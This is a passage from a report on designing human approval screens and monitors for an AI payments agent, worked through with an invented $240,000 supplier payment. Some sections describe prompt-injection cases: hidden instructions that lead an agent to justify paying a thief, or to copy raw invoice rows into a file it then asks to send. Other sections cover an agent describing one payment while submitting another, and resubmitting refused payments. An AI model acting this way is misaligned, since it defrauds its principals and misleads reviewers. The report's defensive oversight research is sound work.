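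If hidden instructions mislead the agent, its summary may give a plausible reason for paying a thief. Even if the agent writes the summary honestly, the summary is separate from the order the bank will execute, so the agent could describe a payment to one account and submit an order for another.

PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about giving one agent the power to create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. Companies used to divide those jobs so that no single employee could invent a supplier and pay it. An agent that supplies every fact on the approval screen partly undoes that division, even if it cannot release money.

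The same problem can arise with a company's own records. If the agent can edit the supplier database, a field taken from it may be no more independent than the agent's summary. The screen should show who or what last changed the field, whether an employee, the agent or an automatic import. The agent should not be able to alter the log of these changes.

The summary can still be useful because the agent may notice details the reviewer would want to know, such as a new delivery address or two invoices with almost identical descriptions. The gate can show these comments labeled as the agent's, and it should flag any that contradict a fact from another system.

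### How payee verification works

Payee verification is the only one of the eleven fields that can draw on customer records held by the payee's bank. Banks in the euro area have had to offer the check since 9 October 2025. The Euro Banking Association's *A match made in heaven?* (2025) sets out the steps. The payer enters the payee's name and account number, and the payer's bank immediately sends both to the payee's bank. The payee's bank compares them with its records and returns an answer before the payer can authorise the transfer.

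| Result | What it means | What the payer's bank must tell the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | No warning is required |
| Close match | The names nearly agree | The account holder's name |
| No match | The names differ | The money may go to an account that the named payee does not hold |
| Check not possible | The payee's bank could not verify the name | The same warning as for no match |

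The UK's version is called Confirmation of Payee. *6 ways to future-proof for FedNow's latest update*, by the consultancy RedCompass Labs, explains that both the UK and EU systems query the payee's bank directly and return an answer within five seconds. The payer can then send, amend or cancel the payment, whatever the result. More than 320 organisations offer the UK check and complete over 2 million checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.

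A close match can mean different things because the payee's bank decides how similar two names must be. One bank might accept "ABC Ltd" for "ABC Limited" while another reports a problem. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) lists small differences in punctuation, word order or legal form as close matches, for which the full account name is returned. For a large payment, the reviewer should see both names in full, because a thief could register a company whose name differs from the supplier's by one word, and some banks might report that as a close match.

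Many honest suppliers fail the check. A company may trade under one name and hold its account under another, or a parent may collect money for its subsidiaries. Long names can also cause a mismatch, because the EU verification scheme allows 140 characters but the euro transfer schemes allow only 70.

The invented company also has to make sure that somebody sees the result of the payee check. EU rules let businesses opt out of verification when they submit several payments as a package, and an agent might well send them that way. Even when a provider runs the check, a doubtful result may not stop the payment. Convera's *Verification of Payee (VoP)* explains that in uploaded files of euro payments, a close match or a check that can't be completed goes ahead automatically, as a match does. A reviewer who relied on that provider to stop doubtful payments would not find out about a close match.

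The gate should get the result of the payee name check before it sends the reviewer an approval request. Some banks return this result in a machine-readable status report. SAP lists separate codes for a completed check, a close match, no match and a check the bank did not complete. For a close match, the report may include the account holder's correct name. The gate can translate these codes into plain words and record when the check took place.

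### Evidence that the checks help

A Scottish public body that regularly sets up new payees began checking all new details before sending money. Its returned payments fell to zero between August and December 2024, compared with the same months of 2023, according to the Scottish Government's *ScotPayments Confirmation of Payee driving efficiency and fraud prevention* (2025). This is encouraging, but it is one organisation with no comparison group, and counting returned payments misses successful fraud, because the thief keeps the money.

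About 10% of the checks run through the Scottish service in 2025 gave no match. At that rate, the invented company's reviewers would see six no-match warnings among their 60 daily requests, although on average only 0.3 of those requests are wrong. At least 19 of every 20 warnings would concern correct payments. The Euro Banking Association expects frequent harmless mismatches to lead people to disregard the warnings, which is another form of habituation. The company's rate could be much lower, since it mostly pays suppliers it already knows, but it should clean up the names in its database before it starts showing warnings.

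People seem to notice the warnings, at least while the service is new. Australian customers spend about three times as long on a no-match result as on a match, IT Brief Australia reported. Customers of one Australian institution abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a no-match result, according to Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year*. Over 10,000 of those payments, about 2%, were headed for accounts on a financial crime list. The rest could include payments to unlisted thieves, payments with mistyped details and legitimate payments.

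*Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, published by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reports a February 2026 survey by the company Latvijas Fakti. The survey found that 68% of the population had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers. These are people's own judgements, and some may have counted a warning about an honest payee as a mistake avoided.

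It is harder to tell how much fraud the checks prevent. RedCompass cites a UK banking industry report that credits name checks and on-screen warnings with reducing one type of fraud, in which victims are tricked into paying the wrong account, to a record low. Total UK fraud losses still rose 4% in 2025, to £1.28 billion. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of Faster Payments scams against consumers was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But it studied the rule that makes banks reimburse victims and the publication of banks' fraud figures, and gives no estimate for name checks. It also could not statistically separate the effects of the policies it studied from other influences. The evidence supports using payee verification but is not enough to estimate the losses it would prevent at the invented company.

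### What a match does not prove

A match means that the payee's bank considers the name and account number to belong together. This helps catch the fraud that Latvijas Banka describes, in which a thief keeps a familiar payee's name but changes the account number. A match does not show that the company owes the money, that the invoice is real or that the amount is right, so the agent could pay the correct supplier twice and get a match both times.

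The result also depends on where the name came from. Suppose the email that gave the supplier's new account number also gave a new name for the supplier, "Marlow Castings Services LLC" instead of "Marlow Castings LLC". A thief who had registered a company under the new name could open an account in that name, and the check would return a match. The payment service should therefore submit the legal name on file before the change, and show the reviewer both names if they differ.

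A thief who controls the supplier's real account would also get a match, as would a dishonest employee who had added a real but useless company to the supplier list under the name on its account.

### Payee verification for US dollar payments

The $240,000 is going through FedNow, and the US has no direct equivalent of the European check. The Federal Reserve introduced a tool for banks in January 2026, and account checks are moving into the treasury software that businesses use to start payments, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026). The Federal Reserve's tool compares a payee's name with a routing number (which identifies a US bank) and an account number. It initially relies on 12 months of past transactions, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Payee Name Verification*.

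RedCompass points out that an account with no earlier payments has no history to search, and that the recipient's bank doesn't vouch for the tool's answer. The tool may recognise a supplier's new account if the supplier's other customers have already paid into it. If the supplier or a thief opened the account last week, the tool will probably find nothing, and this is when the company most needs help.

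The tool can work with any payment rail, but it is available to banks with certain connections to the Federal Reserve, so the invented company would need its own bank to run the check. PYMNTS's *FedNow Readies Cross-Border and Payment Request Pilots* reported that FedNow's planned improvements include a programming interface for the tool. In April, Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Network Intelligence API now available* (2026) announced a service that gives FedNow banks data from across the network. RedCompass describes this service as a way to assess the receiving account's risk before sending a payment, but a low risk score would not show that the account belongs to the supplier.

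### The $240,000 payment, field by field

The table fills in the screen for the invented payment. The supplier's name and all the other details are invented too.

| Field | What the reviewer sees | Is it a reason to call the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact amount and currency | $240,000.00 US dollars, in one payment | No; the amount is normal for this supplier |
| Account to be debited | The company's operating account, ending 4471 | No |
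| Payee's legal name and account | Marlow Castings LLC, account ending 7730 | Yes; the account number is new |
| Payee verification result | No result; the tool found no payments to this account in 12 months | Yes |
| History with this payee | 22 payments in three years, from $185,000 to $262,000, all to an account ending 2218 | Yes; the company has never paid the new account |
| Age and origin of the bank details | Changed nine days ago by a payables clerk after an email from the supplier's usual address; no call on record | Yes; nobody has confirmed the change |
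| Invoice and purchase order | Invoice, order and delivery record agree on $240,000; no earlier payment of this invoice | No |
| Instruction the agent was given | "Pay the approved invoices due today", from the payables manager | No |
| Rail and finality | FedNow; no right to recall the money after release | Not by itself, but a mistake would be costly |
| Deadline | Due today; interest starts after five more days | No; there is time to call |
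| What could not be checked | Whether Marlow Castings holds the new account, and whether it sent the email | Yes |

A thief who has read the supplier's email can wait for a real invoice and then change only the account number. So although this screen shows an ordinary amount, matching paperwork and a request from an employee, the reviewer can't tell from these who will get the money. The supplier's usual email address doesn't help either, because the thief may be writing from it.

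The facts that favour a call all concern the new account. They don't show that fraud is likely, but holding the payment is worth $200 whenever the chance of error is above about 1 in 1,200. The chance is very likely higher than that when a change of account arrives by email and nobody has confirmed it.

A successful name check might not change the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 50 unconfirmed changes is fraudulent, and that the check returns a match for 80% of honest changes and 5% of fraudulent ones. After a match, the chance of fraud would be

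(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.80) ≈ 0.0013,

or about 1 in 785. This is much better than 1 in 50, but still above the threshold for a call. For a $10,000 payment at the same $200 cost, the threshold would be about 1 in 51, and a match would be enough to skip the call.

### Calling the supplier

The FBI advises people to verify any change to payment details with the intended recipient before making it. The reviewer or a colleague should do this by calling a number that was on file before the bank details changed. The gate can display this number with its entry date. If the supplier's phone number changed in the same week as its account number, the gate should show the old phone number. The agent should not choose the number or make the call.

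The caller should ask the supplier to read out its current account number and compare it with the number on the payment order. Asking "does your account end in 7730?" invites a busy person to say yes. The caller should also speak to someone who handles the supplier's banking, since a receptionist or salesperson may not know which account the supplier uses. An incoming call can't replace this step, even if the voice sounds familiar, because the paying company doesn't know who placed it.

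The gate should record who made the call, the number they dialled, whom they reached and the account number that person gave. If that account number matches the one on the order, the reviewer can approve the payment, and the company can mark the account as confirmed for later payments. If nobody with the right knowledge is available, the $240,000 payment should wait.

If the supplier did not request the change, the reviewer should refuse the payment and tell the finance team at once. The team then has to restore the old account number, check whether any of the 340 unreviewed daily payments have gone to the account ending 7730, and warn the supplier and the bank. It should also search the database for other suppliers listed with the 7730 account, because the thief may have posed as more than one supplier.

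## Arranging the facts so they can be checked quickly

A reviewer can have every fact about the $240,000 payment on screen and still miss what they mean together. The account number is in the payment order, the date it changed is in the supplier database's log, and the reason for the change is in an email in a clerk's inbox. None of these looks alarming alone. In the busiest hour, when 30 requests arrive, few reviewers will connect them unless the screen makes it easy.

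*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem that is close to accounts payable. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor, and the filename is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it. Approving it would send the auditor the raw invoice rows, which the user had prohibited.

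The same is true of the $240,000 payment if a thief wrote the email about the supplier's new account. The supplier is genuine and the amount is normal, but the fraud began nine days before the agent made its request.

### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions about requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe.

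The plainest screen gave a short description of the action. A second screen added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The log screen also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order. The summary screen contained the same facts as the log screen, but linked the relevant steps to the request and stated their combined effect.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
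|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower when the same facts were organized into a summary. After adjusting for the type of task, its length, the order of the requests, and differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that organizing the facts changed the rate by -7.9 points, with a 95% interval from -19.7 to 3.8. The summary may therefore have prevented many unsafe approvals, had no effect, or slightly increased them.

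People were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones with the summary than with the short description. Refusals of unsafe requests rose by 31 points and refusals of legitimate ones by only 6, so the summary didn't reduce unsafe approvals simply by making people refuse everything. People also answered 81.7% of questions about the requests correctly with the summary, compared with 76.7% with the log and 57.1% with the short description.

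The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, and none of them reviewed a bank transfer. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory. Half the requests were unsafe, which is the biggest difference from real payment review. Someone who finds a problem in every second request will keep looking for problems, but at the invented company only 1 request in 200 is wrong.

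That company's reviewers see 15,000 requests a year, 75 of them wrong. If the study's rates held there, replacing the log with the summary would prevent about six false approvals a year and cause about 250 more false refusals. At the invented cost of $200 each, the refusals would cost $50,000. The average reviewed payment is $50,000, so the six prevented false approvals would have put about $300,000 at risk. On these rough numbers, the summary looks worth having, although the study doesn't firmly establish either difference.

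The summary helped least when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whichever screen they used. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence compresses such a chain too much, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account. The new account number for the $240,000 payment passed from an email to a clerk, then to the supplier database and then to the payment order. The screen should probably show that path on its own line.

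### Four principles for the screen

Hossain and colleagues based the summary screen on four principles:

1. Quote the user's restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact action that will be carried out, taken from a record the agent can't alter, and check it again if anything changes after the review.
3. State the combined consequence of the action and the steps that led to it.
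4. Link each claim to its evidence, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice example, the reviewer can see from the summary that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The summary doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer compares the restriction at the top of the screen with the consequence just above the buttons and decides whether they conflict.

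The second principle also covers requests that are exact but uninformative. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a short script called setup.py. The prompt is accurate and looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Similarly, approving a request to release "Friday_suppliers.csv" permits whatever payments the file contains.

### The monitor that supplies the evidence

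A screen can show the combined consequence only if software has worked it out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each action the agent takes and ignores the agent's description of it. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor gives that file the history of everything the agent read to make it, so report.csv stays connected to the raw invoice rows whatever its name. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

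The researchers tested the monitor, without human reviewers, at 120 points where the agent's next action would break the rules and 120 where it would not. It caught 107 of the 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It caught 38 of the 40 violations visible in the request itself and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. It also raised 5 false alarms among the 120 harmless actions.

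The monitor caught only 16 of those 80 violations when tested without a running record of earlier steps, and 48 without the links between files and their sources. Without the user's instructions to compare against, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive actions is a poor substitute for the user's actual restriction.

The monitor could also block actions automatically. Without blocking, two small language models acting as agents carried out unsafe actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks. With blocking, the counts fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The 120 attacks were 24 templates, each repeated five times, so they cover less variety than the total suggests.

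The monitor did worse when part of its activity record was missing, catching 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Blocking every "unknown" in that condition reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. A payments department will often have such gaps. If a clerk reads a new account number in an email and types it into the supplier database, no software records that the number came from that email. The company can fix this by requiring the clerk to attach the message that requested the change before the database will save the new bank details.

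### When faster checking brings false confidence

A screen that speeds up checking can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Each person judged four answers with a plain interface and four with a redesigned one, and half the answers were wrong. The plain interface showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The redesign added lists of the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements. Each item had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant step.

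People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the redesign, down from 271. But the published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either interface, 13 of 24. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the redesign and 3.6 without it. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern is worrying for a payment gate, because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to call the supplier.

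The check marks may be part of the explanation. The researchers filled in the list from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met got a green check mark. The summary screen in Hossain and colleagues' study avoided this problem by using a separate record and giving no verdict. Its users' confidence also matched their results slightly better than log users' confidence did, though this measure improves whenever people get more answers right. However, every summary the volunteers saw was meant to be correct, and Hossain and colleagues say the next step is to test whether people notice wrong ones.

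An earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests why describing the agent's process is risky. Twelve people, eight of them from a previous study by the team, reviewed an agent's work using several kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is loose. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The process for the $240,000 payment was also reasonable, since the agent matched the invoice to a purchase order and looked up the account number in the right database. A flowchart of those steps would reassure a reviewer even though the account belonged to a thief.

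Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants often missed a hidden defect while feeling very confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed it. They easily found the defect when a test visibly failed. A missing phone call to a supplier is likewise hidden from the approver unless the gate displays it as a failed check.

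### Do explanations make people trust wrong advice?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments in which 1,626 people judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered law school admission questions, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explaining the advice made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

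Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves. In most earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as solving the problem, so people did neither and accepted the advice. The team tested this in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference in easy mazes, but people followed wrong advice less often when given explanations in hard mazes, where checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced how often they followed wrong advice.

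Later studies mostly fit this account. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review debt collection cases averaging about 55 pages each. Students who got AI recommendations linked to quotations from the case files were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than the others. The gains were clearest where a reviewer would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. The assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes but followed some that they might have avoided on their own. The study compared assistance with no assistance, so we can't separate the benefit of the quotations from that of the recommendations.

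Easier access to evidence doesn't guarantee better decisions. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and highlights the relevant parts. The 14 participants reached correct answers in an average of 130 seconds with the tool, compared with 168 using ordinary logs and links. Accuracy was 82.1% with the tool and 75.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increase in confidence was much clearer, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were right.

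A payment gate should give the reviewer a way to test the agent's answer, which an explanation of how the agent reached it may not do. For example, "I used the account number in the supplier database" can be true without helping the reviewer decide whether the number belongs to the supplier. Quick access to the email isn't much better, since a thief could have written it, and this access could do harm if it leaves the reviewer feeling that the account has been verified. The screen should instead make the phone call as easy as possible.

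### Marking differences and gaps

Designers often put a green tick beside every detail that matches. For the $240,000 payment, the approver would see ticks beside the supplier's name, the amount, the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, and one warning about the account.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to avoid this. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that assessed each car from its photographs and from its specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct.

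People treated it as evidence anyway. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but it also lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people ignored the conflict partly because the screen didn't explain what it meant.

The matching facts about the $240,000 payment are weak evidence too, because a thief who changed only the account number would leave them intact. The gate should therefore list matches in plain text, without ticks, in a less prominent place. It should give differences more space and explain them: "This account is new. All 22 earlier payments went to the account ending 2218."

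The approval screen should also mark gaps clearly. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, participants wanted to know when an agent had looked for something and failed to find it, and the redesigned interface used separate symbols for "unknown" and "contradicted". A payment screen should likewise use different symbols for "No payments to this account found" and "this account belongs to someone else", because they call for different responses.

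Color alone is a poor signal. A participant in Zhang and colleagues' study had trouble seeing red highlights on a web page that was already mostly red, and some reviewers are color-blind. A word such as "unconfirmed" next to the account number avoids both problems. The gate should also save its strongest marking for gaps that would justify a phone call. If an invoice with a slightly different address gets the same red box as an unconfirmed account, reviewers will soon ignore both.

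### The $240,000 payment on one screen

The layout below applies these findings to the invented payment. The company's written rule about changed bank details is also invented. The rows are listed from the top of the screen to the bottom.

| Part of the screen | What the reviewer sees | What one click opens |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and instruction | "Confirm changed bank details by phone before paying." The payables manager asked the agent to "pay the approved invoices due today". | The full payment policy and the log of the agent's task |
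| Exact payment | $240,000.00 to Marlow Castings LLC, account ending 7730, by FedNow | The complete payment order |
| Differences | The account is new; all 22 earlier payments went to the account ending 2218. | Those payments, with dates and amounts |
| Gaps | Nobody has called the supplier. Payee verification gave no result. | The supplier's phone number from before the change, and the verification tool's response |
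| Path of the account number | Email, then payables clerk, then supplier database, then this payment | The email and the database log entry |
| Consequence | $240,000 would go to an account that nobody has confirmed, and the company could not recall it. | The evidence for each part of the statement |
| Buttons | Approve, refuse, ask | |
| Matching facts | The amount is in the usual range; the invoice, purchase order and delivery record agree. | The documents side by side |
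| Agent's comments | Closed until the reviewer opens them | The agent's notes, labeled as its own |

Everything down to the buttons should fit on the screen without scrolling, because a reviewer in a hurry may never see anything below the visible area. The remaining fields, such as the account to be debited and the payment deadline, can appear in smaller type beside the exact payment. If one is unusual, it moves up to the differences.

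Each link should lead to the exact piece of evidence. The email should open at the line with the account number, and the payment history should already be filtered to Marlow Castings. Zhang and colleagues built their tool this way after finding that an ordinary link often opens a page without the filters or search terms the agent used, so the reviewer has to recreate them. In the 96 web tasks they analyzed, only about a quarter of the agent's steps were relevant to its answer. The full log of the agent's work should be available to reviewers, but not on the main screen.

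The payment service should write the consequence statement by filling in templates from its own records. A language model could write a smoother statement, but it might leave out that nobody has confirmed the account. Templates cover only the combinations of facts that their designers anticipated, so when none fits, the screen should show the facts alone, with a note that no summary is available.

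### Whether to show a risk score or a recommendation

Many fraud systems score each payment for how likely it is to be fraudulent. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested such a score with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real card purchases from an online retailer. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent. With the score, the analysts' average decision time fell from 79 to 51 seconds, and they wrongly stopped 12% of legitimate purchases instead of 18.7%. But they caught about half the fraud with or without the score.

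The analysts then saw explanations listing the facts that had raised or lowered the score. The explanations made them slower and more confident but didn't measurably improve their decisions. Explanations built from random or irrelevant facts worked about as well as the real ones. The analysts saw the purchases without scores first, so practice may account for some of the gain in speed when scores were added.

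An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), found that the score made them faster but less accurate, although the evidence that accuracy fell was weak. Half the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, and the analysts could not pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The later experiment is closer to real work, so its results deserve more weight.

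The invented company should probably leave the score off the approval screen. Its most expensive mistake is a false approval, and the score did not help the analysts catch more fraud. In the $240,000 case the score could do harm, because a long-standing supplier, a normal amount and matching paperwork might well produce a low score, which would give the approver a reason to skip the call. The company can still use scores elsewhere, for example to send extra payments to the gate.

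Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when wrong requests are rare. Suppose a payment monitor matched the one Hossain and colleagues built, which caught 89% of wrong requests and raised false alarms on about 4% of correct ones. If 1 request in 200 were wrong, only about one alert in ten would concern a wrong payment. Reviewers would learn to dismiss a bare "violation" label, so the screen should show the facts behind an alert instead.

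Recommendations make more sense for comparing documents. Software could suggest that an invoice matches its purchase order and quote the relevant lines from each, much as the law students' assistant did. The reviewer can use those lines to check the match in seconds. The gate should not recommend approving the whole payment, because no document on the screen can show who owns the new account.

### How the buttons behave

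The approve button should state the amount and destination, as in "Pay $240,000.00 to account ending 7730". It should not be preselected, respond to the Enter key or sit where the previous screen had a "next" button. Each click should approve one payment, unless the company has deliberately grouped several into a batch. If the amount, account or payment rail changes while the reviewer is reading, the button should stop working until the screen has reloaded and marked the change.

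For this payment, the company's rule requires a phone call, so the approve button should stay inactive until someone has recorded one. A message beside the button should give the reason, since a gray button with no explanation looks like a software fault. The gate should lock the button only where a written rule requires a particular check. If it did so for every difference, reviewers would get used to entering whatever text unlocked it.

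The refuse button should cancel the payment order and ask for a reason from a short list, such as "wrong account", "duplicate", "wrong amount" or "suspected fraud". Choosing "suspected fraud" should alert the finance team immediately. If the agent later proposes another payment for the same invoice, the new request should show the earlier refusal and its reason. Otherwise the agent could keep submitting the payment until a less careful reviewer approved it.

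With only those two buttons, a reviewer who is unsure has to guess. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. The fraud analysts could pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague for further research or a call to the customer. They did so for 5.9% of purchases when they worked without the risk score and 2.2% when they had it. When their monitor marks a case as "unknown", Hossain and colleagues suggest sending it to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

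The ask button should keep the payment on hold and send a specific question to a named person. The agent can answer questions about its own work, such as which purchase order it used, but it should never answer questions about who owns an account. The screen should label any answer that comes from the agent. The question and answer should stay attached to the request so another reviewer can take over without starting again.

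When the reviewer of the $240,000 payment presses "ask", the gate offers "call the supplier" as the first choice. If the account number the supplier reads out matches the full number on the payment order, the gate updates the consequence statement to show that the supplier confirmed the account and unlocks the approve button. If the supplier reads out the old number ending in 2218, the gate keeps the approve button locked and shows both numbers next to the refuse button.

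## Setting the time allowed for each decision

The company's rule locks the approve button for the $240,000 payment until somebody reaches the supplier by phone, which could take ten minutes or most of a day. The payment can wait only as long as its time budget allows. That budget runs from the agent's request to the last moment when releasing the payment would still be useful, and it has to cover the wait in the queue, the decision and the release to the bank. Decision time runs from when a reviewer opens the request until they approve or refuse it.

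### Deadlines that bind

Wire transfers have a firm daily deadline. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire® Funds Service and National Settlement Service Operating Hours*, Fedwire accepts customer transfers until 6:45 p.m. Eastern, 15 minutes before it closes, and federal tax payments until 5:00 p.m.

A company's own bank may stop accepting wires before Fedwire closes. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section4A 106*, that state's version of the Article 4A rule on cut-offs, lets a bank set its own cut-off and treat a later order as received at the start of the next business day. Lead Bank's *processing windows* gives a cut-off of 4:00 p.m. Central, two hours before Fedwire closes, so a wire created at 4:05 p.m. on a Monday goes out on Tuesday. A bank can also set a different cut-off for cancellations, so the company should ask for both times. The Federal Reserve plans to open Fedwire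 six days a week instead of five, but the service would still close for two hours each evening.

FedNow has no daily cut-off, but its new business day starts at about 7:01 p.m. Eastern, according to the Federal Reserve's *FedNow® Service Operating Hours*. A payment at 8 p.m. therefore counts towards the next business day, even though the supplier has the money that evening.

The speed of an instant payment doesn't limit how long the review can take. The European Union's instant payments law requires the recipient's bank to make the money available within ten seconds, counted from when the payer's bank receives the order or from a later time that the payer and its bank have agreed on. The review doesn't use up any of the time allowed for the $240,000 FedNow transfer either, because the company's bank receives nothing until the reviewer approves. The reviewer could take an hour or a week without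 breaking the payment system's rules.

The deadline can be much shorter when a payment depends on an exchange rate quote. If a supplier wants euros, the agent might get a quote and put the converted amount in the payment order, only for the quote to expire before anyone approves the payment. Stripe locks rates for five minutes, an hour or a day, for a fee (*The FX Quotes API*), but allows only five minutes for outbound payments (*Class OutboundPaymentQuote.FxQuote*). Another payment company, Airwallex, offers new accounts 1, 15 or 30 minutes by default and up to 24 hours by arrangement.

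If an exchange-rate quote expires in five minutes, the reviewer would feel pressure to decide before calling anyone. The company can avoid this by getting the quote after approval. The reviewer approves the amount in euros and a maximum cost in dollars, and the payment service releases the payment only if the quote is within that maximum.

Due dates often leave more time than they seem to. Suppose the company had chosen Fedwire for the $240,000, through a bank with a 5:00 p.m. Eastern cut-off, and the agent's request reached the gate at 3:30. If release takes ten minutes, that leaves 80 minutes for both the wait in the queue and the decision. A reviewer who hasn't reached the supplier by 4:50 misses the cut-off, and the payment goes out the next business day. But interest on this invoice doesn't start for another five days, so the delay costs nothing, and the reviewer actually has several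 days to decide.

Even after that, waiting may cost little. At a hypothetical rate of 1% a month, interest on $240,000 is $80 a day. If, as before, 1 in 50 unconfirmed changes of bank details is fraudulent and the company recovers half of any loss, paying without a call costs $2,400 on average, as much as 30 days of interest.

An early-payment discount is harder to give up. If the supplier offered 2% off for payment today, missing the deadline would cost $4,800, twice the expected loss from paying without a call. With these numbers, the company would do better on average to pay immediately, though few finance managers would want to defend that decision after a fraud. The company can avoid this choice by confirming the new account on the day someone enters it.

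Payroll leaves the least room for delay, because employees need their wages on payday and a late payment may break the law. The invented company's agent handles only supplier payments, but a company that uses an agent for payroll should have it submit the file several business days early. The reviewer then has time to question an odd entry without holding up everyone's wages.

### What a longer review is worth

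Within the deadline, a longer review makes sense if the errors it catches are worth more than the time it takes. The expected cost of a review lasting *t* seconds is

*p* × *V* × (1 − *r*) × *m*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* + *c* × *t* + *D*(*t*).

The first term is the expected loss from false approvals. A payment of *V* dollars is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer misses the error with probability *m*(*t*), which should fall as the review gets longer. The company then recovers a share *r* of the money and loses the remaining 1 − *r*. The second term is the expected cost of false refusals, where *f* is the chance of refusing a correct payment and *F* is the cost of doing so. The reviewer's time costs *c* per second. *D*(*t*) is the cost of delay, which is usually zero until a deadline passes and then jumps.

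The four approval screens that Hossain and colleagues compared supply numbers to try in the formula. With the full log, the median decision took 22.3 seconds longer than with the short description, and people missed 22.5 percentage points fewer unsafe requests. Suppose that *p* is 0.005, the company recovers half of a mistaken payment (both invented) and a reviewer costs $60 an hour. The extra 22.3 seconds then cost $0.37, and the lower miss rate saves

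0.005 × *V* × 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.0005625 × *V*.

If no deadline passes in the meantime and false refusals cost nothing, the log saves more money than it costs on any transfer above about $660. But people refused 12.5% of legitimate requests with the log, compared with 8.3% without it. The break-even amount rises to about $2,100 if each false refusal costs $20, and to about $15,400 if each costs $200, the invented company's own figure.

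The table splits the same calculation into two steps, using the screen with exact details as the halfway point.

| Change of screen | Extra time | Fewer errors missed | Pays above, if false refusals are free | Pays above, at $20 each | Pays above, at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
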